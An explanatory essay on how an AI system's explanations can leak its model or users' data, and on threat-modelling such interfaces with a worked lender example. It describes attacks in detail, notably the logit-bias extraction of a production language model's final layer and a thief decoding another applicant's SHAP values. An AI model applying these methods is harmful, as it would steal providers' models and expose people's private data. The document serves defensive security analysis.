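# Deciding what an AI system's explanations should reveal, given who might attack it

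## What an explanation gives away, and what a threat model is

Explainable AI is the part of machine learning that gives people reasons for a model's outputs. A bank that refuses a loan because of a model's score can list the factors that counted against the applicant. A hospital that uses a model to read scans can mark the region of the image that led to the result. People ask for these reasons because they contain information that the output alone lacks, but some recipients can misuse that information. A competitor may use explanations to copy the model, a stranger may learn something private about another person, and an applicant may learn what to write on a form to get a loan he should not have.

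Whoever builds the explanation interface, the part of a system that returns reasons for an output, therefore has to decide what those reasons contain and who receives them. Computer security has a standard tool for such decisions, called a threat model. It is a written statement of what needs protection, who might attack it, and what that attacker wants, knows and can do.

### One lender, six kinds of explanation

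Take an invented lender that scores applicants on three features:

score = 2 × income − 3 × missed payments + 0.5 × years at address

Income is in units of €10,000, and the lender approves anyone who scores 5 or more. One applicant earns €30,000, has missed one payment and has lived at her address for two years. Her values are (3, 1, 2) and her score is 6 − 3 + 1 = 4, so the lender declines her.

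The **input gradient** is how fast the model's output changes as each feature changes, at one particular input. Here it is (2, −3, 0.5): another €10,000 of income adds 2 points, another missed payment costs 3, another year at the address adds half a point. Because the score is a weighted sum, the gradient is the same for every applicant and is simply the list of weights. In a neural network it would vary from input to input. (It has to be the gradient of the score. The yes-or-no decision is flat except for a jump at 5, so its own gradient would be zero for almost everyone.)

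A **feature attribution** gives each feature a number for its contribution to the output. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced the method called SHAP, which starts from the model's average prediction, brings in the applicant's features one at a time, records how the expected prediction moves, and averages those movements over every possible order. For a linear model with independent features this shrinks to a short formula, the weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average value. Suppose the lender's average applicant has values (4, 0.5, 4), which makes the average score 8.5. Then:

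- income: 2 × (3 − 4) = −2
- missed payments: −3 × (1 − 0.5) = −1.5
- years at address: 0.5 × (2 − 4) = −1

Together these take 8.5 down to her 4. *Interprétabilité des modèles* (2020), a French review of explanation methods for insurance, shows that the sum always works out this way for a linear model.

However, the attributions depend on the point of comparison someone chooses. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) lists an applicant with zero for every feature as another common choice. The same woman's attributions against that baseline are 6, −3 and 1, and her income now counts in her favour. According to the same paper, the average is arguably a reasonable choice for linear models, but the mean of a discrete feature generally has no natural interpretation. For example, the average number of missed payments may be a fraction, which no real applicant could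 have.

LIME, another attribution method, queries the model on many variations of one input and fits a simple linear model to the answers, counting the closest variations most. Since the lender's score is already linear, fitting it in the original units would more or less return its weights again.

A **counterfactual explanation** gives a nearby input for which the decision would have been different. If this applicant had earned €35,000 (an income value of 3.5), she would have scored 5 and got the loan. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed this form in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* for people subject to automated decisions, because it describes which external facts the decision depended on without describing the model's internal workings. Their ideal counterfactual changes as little as possible, but the size of a change depends on how one weighs a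 difference in salary against a difference in years of residence. They think several diverse counterfactuals will often help more than the single closest one. This applicant could also get the loan by changing either of two other features alone. Four years at her address would bring her score to exactly 5, and a clean payment record would bring it to 7.

A **rule-based explanation** gives conditions that together are enough for the decision. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, get theirs from a decision tree, a model made of successive yes-or-no splits, by following a case's path from the top to its end point. The lender has no tree, but it can still offer a true rule: it declines anyone with an income below €35,000, at least one missed payment and no more than two years at the address. Nobody who meets all three conditions can reach 5.

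A **global surrogate** is a simple model released to describe the whole system. The lender might publish one that approves people who earn at least €25,000 and have no missed payments, approves those who earn at least €40,000 and have one, and declines everybody else. This surrogate correctly predicts the decision for our applicant. However, it predicts a refusal for a person who earns €20,000, has no missed payments and has spent four years at one address, when that person actually scores 6 and receives a loan.

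The last type of explanation is a **plain list of reasons**, in this case "income too low" and "recent missed payment". One way to pick the reasons, described in the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB)'s official commentary on credit notices, *Comment for 1002.9*, is to take the factors on which the applicant's score fell furthest below the average for all applicants. For this lender, that gives the same ranking as the SHAP values, limited to the top two. The CFPB considers more than four reasons unlikely to help, and it does not ask creditors to describe how or why a factor counted, so "income" alone would be enough. The lender's wording reveals slightly more because it includes the direction.

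| Explanation | What the lender returns | What it contains beyond "declined" |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | (2, −3, 0.5) | Every weight in the formula; nothing about this applicant |
| SHAP values | −2, −1.5, −1, from a base of 8.5 | Weights, her values and the averages, mixed together |
| Counterfactual | Income of €35,000 | With her other two values, a point exactly on the approval line |
| Rule | Three conditions that guarantee refusal | The outcome for a whole group of applicants |
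| Global surrogate | Two income limits | A rough prediction for anybody at all |
| Plain reasons | "Income too low", "recent missed payment" | Which features hurt her most, and in which direction |

### The terms of a threat model

The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, written by fifteen practitioners, defines threat modelling as analysing representations of a system to highlight concerns about its security and privacy. It summarises the process as asking what the team is working on, what can go wrong, what to do about it, and whether the job was good enough. The vocabulary comes from general computer security and applies to machine learning with few changes.

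An asset is something of value that needs protection. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling*, a guide for software teams, lists machine learning models, training data and user privacy as examples. The lender has at least three assets that explanations could affect: the secrecy of its formula, the personal data of its applicants, and the correctness of its decisions, meaning that loans go to people who are likely to repay.

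The adversary is anyone who stands to gain from harming an asset, and need not be an outsider. Viganò and Magazzeni (2018), in *Explainable Security*, list a system's designers, users, analysts, defenders and attackers, and add that one party can fill several of these roles, so an attacker may also be a user. For example, an applicant who wants to understand her refusal fills in the same web form as one who is looking for a figure to falsify.

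The US standards institute NIST (2025) groups adversaries' goals into three categories. An availability breakdown stops other people from using the system, an integrity violation makes it produce the outputs the adversary wants, and a privacy compromise leaks restricted information. NIST counts model theft as a privacy compromise, along with the exposure of personal data. For explanations, it seems better to treat these two separately, since an explanation can put one at risk without affecting the other.

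Knowledge is what the adversary already knows about the system. In a white-box attack, as NIST uses the term, the adversary knows the system fully, including its training data and architecture. In a black-box attack, the adversary knows little or nothing about the system and can only use the interface as any customer would. Everything in between is grey-box. Someone who has filled in the lender's form once has grey-box knowledge, because he knows the three features but none of the weights.

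Capability covers what the adversary can do. NIST distinguishes six kinds, and the two that matter most for a lender's explanations are query access, which is the ability to submit inputs and receive answers, and control over the data that the model sees when it makes a decision. The number of requests an adversary can make, called the query budget, matters as much as the kind of capability. A private applicant might manage one or two applications a year, but a loan broker could send hundreds in a week without looking odd.

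A trust boundary is a line between parts of a system that deserve different levels of trust. Microsoft's examples include a service's programming interface. The lender's boundary is at the web form, which separates staff who are allowed to see the formula from the public. Security teams usually worry about what comes in across such a boundary, but an explanation is information the lender deliberately sends out.

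Microsoft asks that a written threat include the actor, any preconditions, what the actor does, and the consequences for assets and users. One entry in the lender's threat model could be: "A rival lender that can submit applications through the web form collects the gradients we return, and our formula is no longer secret."

### Why the list of adversaries comes first

Ranking the six explanations from most to least revealing and picking one from the middle may not be a good way to decide what to reveal. Ranked by technical detail, the gradient would come near the top and the plain reasons at the bottom.

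The harm an explanation can do depends on who reads it. The gradient gives a rival the whole formula except the pass mark, which is ruinous for the lender. A nosy neighbour who finds the applicant's letter on the stairs learns nothing about her from the gradient, because every applicant would have received the same three numbers. If the letter gives two plain reasons instead, the rival learns only that a lender considers income and missed payments, which he could have guessed, but the neighbour learns that the applicant has missed a payment. The shorter explanation therefore protects the lender's formula but exposes the applicant's private information. Nobody can choose a safe level of detail until someone has said whether the threat is the rival, the neighbour, or both.

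Viganò and Magazzeni point out that a system can be secure against one threat model and insecure against another, for instance safe from outsiders but open to insiders. The broadest evidence that this applies to explanations comes from *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026), which compares 25 studies of attacks that use explanations to copy models or expose private data. It found no family of explanations that was uniformly unsafe. The risk depended on which signal the explanation carried, how the attacker obtained it, which asset was the target and what the attacker already knew. This is a good reason to distrust blanket verdicts on SHAP or counterfactuals. *SoK* does not rank the attacks, because the studies measured success in different ways, so its results are a poor basis for any new ranking.

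Starting from adversaries carries the risk of leaving some of them out. Microsoft urges teams to challenge the security assumptions in their design, such as the assumption that all authenticated users have benign intent. A lender makes that assumption if it considers explanations safe because applicants see only those for their own cases. Starting from adversaries can also lead a team to focus on them too narrowly. The Threat Modeling Manifesto lists exaggerated attention to adversaries, assets or techniques among its "anti-patterns", habits that spoil the work. A team that thinks only about attackers will conclude that giving no explanation is safest, and will lose sight of why it was offering explanations.

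### What withholding costs

Most people who read an explanation are honest. A recipient, meaning anyone to whom the lender deliberately gives one, may be the person it decided about, a member of its own staff, a developer or an auditor, and their needs differ a good deal. (The law in some places also obliges lenders to give reasons.)

First, an explanation can help people find mistakes. Suppose the missed payment on the applicant's record belongs to someone else with a similar name. With the record corrected, her score would be 7 and she would comfortably get the loan, but if she is told only "declined", she has little reason to look for the error. The sample refusal letters in CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002* give the creditor's reasons along with a notice that the applicant may dispute inaccurate information with the credit reporting agency that supplied it. That notice is much less useful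 without the reasons.

Wachter and colleagues say an explanation should help the person concerned understand the decision, give her grounds to contest it, and show what would have to change for a better result next time. The lender's plain reasons are passable for understanding and contesting the decision, but poor for showing what would have to change. They contain no amounts, so she cannot tell whether she needs another €5,000 or another €50,000. They also omit her address, because it came third, even though two more years in the same flat will get her the loan if nothing else changes. That is probably the easiest of her three routes. The 1976 legislative history of the US credit law, quoted in Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, gives short residence in the area as its first example of a reason that consumers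 would benefit from knowing.

There is a little evidence on how people respond to fuller answers. Sokol and Flach built Glass-Box, a talking program that explains loan decisions. People could ask it why an invented applicant was refused, why the decision was made despite a given feature, or what would happen if some detail were different. Sokol and Flach collected comments from six AI experts and eleven visitors to a research festival. Many were satisfied with the answers and felt that the personalised ones gave them what they had been looking for, which the default explanation had not. The most common worry was that nobody could argue with the machine or persuade it that it was wrong. All seventeen were volunteers who had already shown an interest in the device, so their comments are suggestive at best.

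Glass-Box was also useful to auditors, who check a system on behalf of others. When asked whether a decision was fair, it searched for a counterfactual that changed a protected attribute such as age or gender, and flagged the case if it found one. "What if" questions can also reveal obvious faults, such as a model in which a higher income lowers the score. This work requires more detail than any applicant needs. Sokol and Flach want designers to weigh transparency against security explicitly during design, and the right balance can differ by recipient. In the lender's case, applicants would lose little if they were not shown the gradient, because few could do anything with it that a counterfactual would not do better, but withholding it from the auditor could hide a weight that works against everyone who has recently moved house.

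## How threat modelling is done for machine learning interfaces

A team that models threats usually draws a diagram of how data moves through the system, marks the trust boundaries, and lists the assets and the threats to them. It then ranks the threats, chooses controls, and checks that the controls work. The lender could do this for its explanation endpoint, the address on its server that receives an application and returns a decision with reasons.

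### The steps, applied to the lender

The drawing might show an applicant or a broker sending in the web form and the lender fetching the payment record from a credit reporting agency. The model then computes a score. A separate program, the explainer, takes the application and the score, looks up the average applicant in a file of past customers, and writes the reasons. One copy goes to the applicant and another to a log that staff and the auditor can read.

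Even this rough sketch shows that explanations open an additional route to other people's data, because the lender needs the file of past customers to compute SHAP values but not to compute a score. The log is easy to forget, but anyone who can read it has access to every explanation the lender ever sent.

Trust boundaries come next, and their exact position matters. *Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE* (Mauri and Damiani, 2022) examines a system that predicts faults in solar power stations. Devices at each station sign their measurements, which stops an outsider from inserting false ones. But the operator adds the training labels later, on its own platform, so the signatures don't protect against someone who flips the labels there. The lender has a similar gap, because the credit agency vouches for the payment record but nobody vouches for the income that the applicant types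 in.

After listing the assets and threats, the team ranks the threats. DREAD, an older scoring method, rates each threat from 1 to 10 on damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability, then averages the five ratings. In the solar case, impersonation in the training data stream scored 4.0, tampering with that data 4.4 and tampering with the model 5.2, all "medium risk". Mauri and Damiani used DREAD only for a quick first pass, because different people give the same threat different ratings. Averaging also seems to be a problem, because a threat that could close the business would still average only 4.4 if it scored 10 for damage and 3 on everything else.

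The lender might remove the gradient from the public reply and cap requests per person. A colleague with access to only the web form could test these controls by trying to work out the weights. Mauri and Damiani think no team can list every failure at the first attempt, so the team needs to repeat the whole exercise as the system and the known attacks change.

### STRIDE, and where it is too coarse

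Most teams want a checklist of threats, and the best known is STRIDE, which Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg devised at Microsoft. Its name comes from the initials of six kinds of threat, each of which violates a property that a secure system should have.

| Threat | Property it violates | Example at the lender's endpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authenticity | A stranger applies in the applicant's name and reads why she was refused |
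| Tampering | Integrity | Someone alters the file of past customers, so the SHAP values blame the wrong feature |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiability | The lender deletes its log and denies telling her that €35,000 would be enough |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | A rival reads the weights off a gradient |
| Denial of service | Availability | A flood of requests ties up the explainer, and honest applicants get no reasons |
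| Elevation of privilege | Authorization | An applicant edits his web request and receives the auditor's version |

Threat modelling is worth doing because identity checks, protected logs and request limits address many of the threats in the table, and a team that thinks only about the wording of explanations could easily miss these defences.

When deciding what an explanation should contain, though, nearly every threat falls under STRIDE's information disclosure category. That category includes both the rival and the nosy neighbour, although an explanation that is safe from one may not be safe from the other. An applicant who learns that €35,000 is enough and then invents a payslip doesn't fit well in any category. The lender meant to disclose that figure, and the harm is a wrong decision, which would count as tampering under STRIDE.

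STRIDE also treats disclosure as a failure, but an explanation endpoint is meant to disclose information. An entry such as "Information disclosure: medium" therefore gives the lender almost no information. The lender needs a separate entry for each combination of reader, asset and kind of explanation.

### What the machine learning versions add

Mauri and Damiani's adaptation, STRIDE-AI, starts from assets. For each one, the team uses failure mode and effects analysis to ask what it is for, what it must not do and how it could fail, then matches each failure to a STRIDE category. Asking what the asset must not do is useful when the asset is an explanation. The lender might answer that the explanation must not let a reader compute the weights or learn about another customer.

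STRIDE-AI also redefines the six properties for models. It defines a model as confidential if using it "exposes no information but the model's input and output". This definition cannot distinguish an explanation that reveals a gradient from one that gives two plain reasons, because every explanation is a breach if explanations are not part of the output, and none is if they are.

The definition for training data is more helpful. It treats training data as confidential if an observer learns the same about any one record as they would if a random record had replaced it. Suppose the lender's average comes from 100 past customers, and one who earned €40,000 is replaced by one who earned €240,000. Average income rises from 4 to 4.2 units, and the base included with every SHAP explanation rises from 8.5 to 8.9. Anyone who sees both bases can tell that the data changed, so the SHAP output doesn't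 meet the definition. A gradient does, as long as the weights stay the same.

The STRIDE-AI tables of data, models and artefacts have no row for explanations, and the row for a model's inferences leaves out confidentiality. A lender that copied these tables would overlook what its explanations could reveal to an attacker, so it has to add explanations as a separate asset.

Bitton, Maman and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems*, describe attackers in more detail, listing eleven kinds of access. They distinguish someone who can query a model and see its confidence in each answer from someone who sees only the decision. An attacker's capability therefore depends partly on what the model's replies contain. An obvious extension is to add another kind of access for people who receive explanations.

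LINDDUN, a method for modelling privacy threats from the Belgian university KU Leuven, also works from a data-flow diagram. Its categories are linking, identifying, non-repudiation, detecting, data disclosure, unawareness and unintervenability, and non-compliance. Linking would cover someone who matches two anonymous explanations because both describe a customer with the same unusual values. Detecting would cover someone who learns only that a person applied. Non-repudiation is a property to protect in STRIDE but a threat in LINDDUN, since a person may have good reason to want to deny something. Unawareness means that people do not know what happens to their data, so a lender that explains nothing has a problem under LINDDUN but not under STRIDE.

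MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue that the US non-profit still updates, lists techniques that attackers use against AI systems and marks each as feasible, demonstrated or realized. It also lists mitigations, and four in the July 2026 release bear on explanations:

- "Predictive AI Output Obfuscation" advises operators to return only what the application requires, for example by withholding confidence scores or giving fewer digits. (Older copies, such as CIRCL's *mitre atlas course of action*, call it "Passive ML Output Obfuscation".)
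- "Limit Public Release of Information" covers technical information about the AI an organisation uses.
- "Limit Model Artifact Release" covers data, algorithms and models, including ones merely representative of those in use. The lender's published surrogate would arguably count.
- "Limit AI Service Query Volume and Rate" covers caps per user, account or device.

The entry on output lists scores, rankings, labels and metadata but not explanations, so the lender has to extend the entry to cover them. The entry on query limits warns that they may not stop attacks that need few requests. The lender's gradient is an extreme case, since a rival needs only one request.

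A catalogue also covers only the threats its contributors have added. *Threat Assessment in Machine Learning based Systems* (Tidjon and Khomh, 2022) compared ATLAS with attack scenarios from an incident database and the research literature, and found threats that ATLAS did not then include. ATLAS has grown a good deal since, but a system that withstands every listed attack could still be vulnerable to others.

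The goals, knowledge levels and capabilities described earlier come from NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025). It defines terms and lists known mitigations, but does not set out a procedure. It is mainly useful here for ensuring that a lender and its auditor mean the same thing by "black-box". It also sorts attacks by the stage of a system's life at which they happen, and attacks that use explanations mostly happen during deployment, after training.

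### A published case: the pedestrian detector

Complete threat models of machine learning systems are rarely published. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SecMLOps*, give one for software that detects pedestrians in camera images, for uses such as self-driving cars. Their diagram has sixteen elements: two outside sources (one of images, one of pretrained models), four processes, seven data flows and three data stores. They rated the likelihood of each STRIDE threat for each element, 96 ratings in all, and used colours to show the severity of the impact. A security engineer judged likelihood from known attack patterns, a system architect judged the effect on the system, and an operations engineer judged the consequences for running it.

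Six of the 96 ratings are high. Five of these concern the incoming images, which someone could fake, alter or cut off, and the sixth is for denial of service against the deployed detector. Information disclosure is rated medium for eight elements and low for the other eight.

That may be right for a pedestrian detector, where a missed person matters more than a stolen model. But according to the paper, disclosure could allow both model stealing and membership inference, which is working out whether a given record was in the training data. The matrix covers both with a single "M", although model stealing harms the company and membership inference harms a person in a photograph. The matrix also handles adversarial examples poorly. These are inputs altered slightly to fool a model. According to the paper's text, they pose a high risk in deployment, yet the matrix's only high rating for that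 process is for denial of service. STRIDE has no natural category for an input that arrives by the proper route and is meant to mislead.

The controls for confidentiality are encryption and role-based access, which gives staff only the permissions their jobs require. Both are sensible against outsiders, but neither limits what an explanation reveals to an authorised reader, who may be the attacker. The team chose another control, training on adversarial examples, after its data scientist demonstrated a working attack. Such a demonstration is probably more persuasive than a letter marking the threat in a matrix.

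### Two attacks that led to less detailed output

In 2015 Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart reconstructed recognisable faces from a facial recognition model (*Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*). Their attack needed only a person's name and the model's confidence scores. It started from a blank image and repeatedly adjusted the pixels to raise the model's confidence that the image showed that person. When they rounded the scores to the nearest tenth, the attack failed, because most small adjustments no longer changed the score and so there was no way to work out which ones helped.

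A year later Tramèr and colleagues, in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, used confidence scores to copy models. For a simple model, each score gives an equation whose unknowns are the model's weights. The lender's model has three weights and possibly a constant, so four exact scores from suitably different applicants would be enough to recover the whole model. Rounding the scores was a weaker defence here. At two or three decimal places, the copies were worse but still much better than those made from the decisions alone.

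These papers clearly influenced the standard advice, and MITRE's entry on output obfuscation now recommends reducing the precision of confidence scores. It is harder to show that they led any particular company to do so. Later work has also lowered expectations of this defence. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (Choquette-Choo et al., 2021) showed that an attacker can infer whether a record was in the training data from the model's decisions alone, about as well as with full scores. Rounding scores can therefore stop some attacks but only slow others, and some it barely affects.

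*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini and colleagues, 2024) shows the effect on companies much more plainly. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To choose it, the model computes an internal list of, say, 2,000 numbers and multiplies that list by a fixed matrix, which yields a score for each of tens of thousands of possible tokens. Every list of scores is a weighted sum of the matrix's 2,000 columns. Someone who collects more than 2,000 complete score lists will find that only 2,000 of them are linearly independent, which reveals the length of the model's internal list. The score lists also reveal the matrix, up to an unknown change of coordinates.

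No provider returned log-probabilities for every token. OpenAI's interface returned them for only the top few, but let customers add a bias to any token they chose, for instance to ban a word. Carlini and colleagues added a large bias to one token after another to push each into the top few, then read its log-probability and subtracted the bias. For less than $20, they recovered the final layer of two older OpenAI models. They estimated that recovering the same layer of GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost under $2,000.

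The researchers informed the companies before publishing, and both OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to make the attack harder. The defences in the paper include refusing to combine the bias with the probabilities in one request. Each feature had looked harmless on its own, which is an argument for drawing the whole interface before judging any part of it. Slower attacks described in the paper could still obtain the information after the change. They use no probabilities and instead search for the bias at which the model's chosen token changes. The damage was limited, because one layer is a small part of a model.

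Restricting the output also had a drawback, because customers could use the weakness to notice when a provider had quietly replaced a model, as *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) points out. That paper found much the same weakness independently.

### Whether anyone does this, and whether the attackers are realistic

There is little evidence on practice, and what exists is discouraging. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of twelve professionals in security and machine learning. Five had encountered security vulnerabilities in machine learning projects they worked on. The answers did not support the researchers' expectation that industry policies handle such threats properly. Participants considered information disclosure and tampering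 the most critical of the STRIDE threats. But of the eight with neural network experience, five chose poisoned training data as the attack that best described the danger to such models, and only one chose reverse engineering of the model.

In a survey of twelve volunteers found through a conference and an alumni board, people with a security education were more likely to worry about attacks on machine learning, while an education in machine learning showed no such link. The sample is too small to establish this, and the survey did not directly ask whether the volunteers model threats. If the pattern holds more widely, the people who build explainers are not the ones most inclined to ask who might misuse them. Grofsky (2025) cites an industry survey in which only 10% of IT leaders were confident that their threat modelling covered most of their applications. That figure is for software in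 general, and coverage of machine learning is unlikely to be better.

Some of this neglect may be reasonable if the attackers in research papers are unrealistic. *Computer Systems Have 99 Problems, Let's Not Make Machine Learning Another One* (Mohaisen and Chen, 2019) argues that theoretical threat models often assume attackers with unbounded capabilities. One example is an attack that adds noise to the numbers a malware detector computes from a program. The attacker would have to change values inside the detector to do this, and if they altered the program instead, it might no longer run. Similarly, an attack on the lender might require a negative number of missed payments, which no credit agency would report.

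*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse et al., 2024) surveyed 271 practitioners. It found that every attack studied was relevant to some system in use, but that research often assumes attackers have information that is seldom available in practice. This seems to be a reason to check what each attack requires rather than to dismiss them all.

An attacker can more realistically get some explanations than a large number of them, since the lender itself sends them to applicants. No private applicant could collect 10,000 explanations, so the lender should worry about an attack that needs that many only if a broker or partner company could collect them.

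Viganò and Magazzeni organise the explanation of a system's security around "Six Ws": who gives and receives it, what it covers, where people find it, when they get it, why they need it, and how it is expressed. They explicitly include attackers under "who", as readers with their own needs, such as learning why an attack failed.

The Six Ws deal with security rather than credit decisions, but they also apply to a credit applicant who has lied about his income. A counterfactual explanation gives him the information he needs, because it tells him that his attempt failed because the figure was too low, and by how much. The question of "when" is also relevant, since a tool that lets people try out figures before applying is far more useful to a liar than a letter that arrives after a refusal. The Six Ws do not cover how many explanations a reader can collect or what he already knows, and a description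 of an attacker needs both.

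## Describing an attacker who can see explanations

Security research usually describes an attacker's position with a single label, black-box or white-box. This works fairly well for a service that returns only decisions, because an outsider has to work out the weights from a great many answers, but it works badly for a service that also returns explanations.

### Why "black-box" is not enough

Suppose the lender keeps its formula on a locked server but returns the input gradient with every decision. A rival cannot read the file of weights, so it is a black-box attacker by the usual definition. But the gradient in the first reply is (2, −3, 0.5), which is the list of weights. Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* that this holds for any linear model, however many features it has. They concluded that a company offering standard gradient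 explanations through a programming interface would effectively reveal its model. Copying a neural network takes more than one gradient, but each gradient still contains one number per input feature, whereas a score is a single number.

*MEGEX* (Miura, Hasegawa and Shibahara, 2021) describes an attacker who copies an image classifier using images he generates himself. To generate useful ones, he needs to know how changing each pixel would change the classifier's output. Without explanations, he has to estimate this by nudging an image in random directions and querying the classifier again. Gradient explanations give him the exact values. Miura and colleagues still call the classifier a black box, which is accurate in that its parameters stay hidden, but the attacker can now make the same calculation as someone who has the model.

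Researchers also use the label "black-box" differently. *Inferring Sensitive Attributes from Model Explanations* (Duddu and Boutet, 2022) assumes that a black-box attacker does not know the model's architecture. *Please Tell Me More* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the attacker knows the architecture and has data resembling the training data. If a lender reads only that both attacks work "in a black-box setting", it cannot tell whether any of its adversaries could carry them out.

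### Six things to write down

Oksuz and colleagues replace the label with a description in six parts:

- the goal of the attack and the asset it harms
- model knowledge, meaning what the attacker knows about the parameters, architecture and training data
- the prediction output he sees, such as a bare decision or an exact score
- explanation acquisition, meaning which explanation he gets and how
- auxiliary data, meaning any other relevant information he holds
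- the query budget, including whether he can choose each request after seeing the last answer

The main benefit is that model knowledge and explanation acquisition are listed separately. A lender that keeps its model on a locked server but returns a gradient with every reply can enter "none" for model knowledge and "all the weights" for explanation acquisition.

Here is the description for a rival firm and for someone who has stolen our applicant's refusal letter, which in this case includes her SHAP values.

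| | Rival firm | Letter thief |
|---|---|---|
| Goal and asset | Copy the formula; the model's secrecy | Learn the applicant's income and payment record; her privacy |
| Model knowledge | The three features, from the web form | The three features, from the letter |
| Prediction output | "Approved" or "declined" | "Declined" |
| Explanation acquisition | A counterfactual with each refusal of its own test applications | Another person's SHAP values: −2, −1.5, −1 |
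| Auxiliary data | Records of its own customers | Her name and address |
| Query budget | 300 applications through a broker, each chosen after the last reply | Two applications in his own name |

Neither attacker knows the weights, so both would get the same label, but they have little else in common. For example, a limit of five applications a month would seriously hinder the rival but not the thief.

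The thief needs only two applications to work out what her attributions mean. He applies once with an income of €50,000 and gets an attribution of +2 for income, then again with €20,000 and gets −4. Each €10,000 is therefore worth 2 points, and an income of €40,000 would get zero, so her −2 for income means that she earns €30,000. He can't invent a payment record, since that comes from the credit agency, but if his clean record gets +1.5, he can infer from her −1.5 that she has missed at least one payment.

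The query budget is the hardest entry to compare between attackers because requests differ so much. One request for a SHAP explanation may make the service run its model many times, and one gradient for an image may contain thousands of numbers. A budget of a hundred queries is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what each query returns.

### Five ways to get hold of an explanation

An acquisition path is a way for an adversary to obtain an explanation or its equivalent. Oksuz and colleagues found five such paths in the studies they reviewed, and each bypasses a different set of controls.

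The simplest way for an attacker to see an explanation is to ask for one. A lender's rival can apply for a loan and receive a counterfactual explanation. Encryption and staff permissions don't prevent this, because the lender intends applicants to read the explanation. Limiting requests helps against attacks that need many, but an attacker can spread requests over several identities, and some attacks need very few.

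If the lender stops sending explanations, an attacker may still be able to derive them. An applicant with one missed payment and two years at his address could apply with an income of €40,000 and be approved, then apply with €30,000 and be declined. By repeatedly halving the gap between approved and declined incomes, he can find the threshold of about €35,000, which is the counterfactual the lender withheld. *Exploiting Explanations for Model Inversion Attacks* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes a more elaborate attack on systems that recognise faces, emotions or handwritten digits. The researchers trained their own model for the same task, computed its explanations, and trained another network to guess such explanations from the target system's predictions alone. The guessed explanations helped them reconstruct the original images better than predictions alone did, though less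 well than real explanations. Removing, rounding or blurring the official explanation does not prevent these attacks, because the attacker never uses it.

An attacker can also read an explanation that the service produced for someone else, as the letter thief does. Luo, Jiang and Xiao (2022) studied this case in *Feature Inference Attack on Shapley Values*, using a loan platform as their example. They point out that explanations are shared more widely than application forms. A company may send them to an outside provider that checks for bias, a customer may post hers on social media, and both may send them unencrypted because they don't think of them as sensitive. With some tools, the thief wouldn't even need to infer the customer's inputs. According to Luo and colleagues, the demonstrations of IBM's AIX360 and of the SHAP library showed the inputs next to the attributions, while Google's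 showed only the attributions. Zhao and colleagues add that explanations can also leak through breached storage or interception.

Request limits do little on this path because an honest customer has already made the request the attacker needs. Differential privacy in training, which mathematically limits how much any one training record can change the model, doesn't help either, because the applicant's record may never have been in the training data.

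Insiders can attack using privileged access. Cohen and Giryes (2022), in *Membership Inference Attack Using Self Influence Functions*, used a score for how strongly a record affects the model's own error on that record, and found it an excellent indicator of whether the record was in the training data. Applicants don't have the access needed to compute this score, but at the lender it might appear on a debugging screen that lists the past customers who most influenced a decision. An employee who can open the training file does not need this attack, so the more likely attacker is a contractor who can see the screen but not the file. Changes to the lender's web form will not affect what this contractor can do.

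The last path is a published global model, such as the lender's surrogate with its two income limits. Naretto, Monreale and Giannotti (2022) tested decision-tree surrogates in *Evaluating the privacy exposure of interpretable global explainers* and found that they increased the exposure of people in the training data. Two income limits probably reveal nothing about any single customer, but a large tree with a branch for a handful of unusual people might. Logins and request limits don't apply to a file that anyone can download, and withdrawing the file doesn't affect the copies people already have. The lender therefore has to test a surrogate before publishing it.

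### Who asks, who is described and who attacks

Suppose a broker fills in the lender's form on the applicant's behalf, and the lender emails its explanation to the broker. A hacker who has guessed the broker's password reads the email. The broker is the caller, who makes the request. The applicant is the data subject, whose record the explanation describes, and the hacker is the adversary.

Oksuz and colleagues want threat models to name all three, because treating two of them as the same person can hide the boundary that matters. If the lender has a rule to explain a case only to the person concerned or her authorised agent, it followed that rule here, but the hacker still has her details.

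One person can also change roles during an attack. While the letter thief calibrates, he is the caller, the data subject and the adversary, and the lender records only a customer asking about himself. When he reads the applicant's letter, he is only the adversary, and the lender has no record of it.

Duddu and Boutet describe two threat models that differ in just this way, though they class both as black-box. In both, the attacker tries to infer a person's race or sex from an explanation. In the first, he sees explanations of cases that other people submit, and race and sex are among the inputs. In the second, he submits the cases himself, to a model whose builder has removed both attributes. At the lender, the first attacker would be someone who reads the log and the second someone who uses the form, and they would require different precautions.

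### Marginal leakage

Even a full description of the attacker does not tell the lender how much harm its explanations do. For that it needs the marginal leakage, which is how much better an attack does with the explanation than the same attack does without it:

marginal leakage = M(o, e, K, Q) − M(o, K, Q)

M is the attack's success on some measure where higher is better, such as the share of correct guesses. The attacker has the prediction output o, auxiliary knowledge K and query budget Q in both terms, and the explanation e only in the first. (If the measure is an error, where lower is better, the subtraction goes the other way round.)

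A thief steals 100 refusal letters and wants to know which recipients have missed a payment. Sixty of them have. If the letters contain only the word "declined", and he knows roughly how common missed payments are among refused applicants, his best strategy is to guess "yes" every time, which makes him right 60 times.

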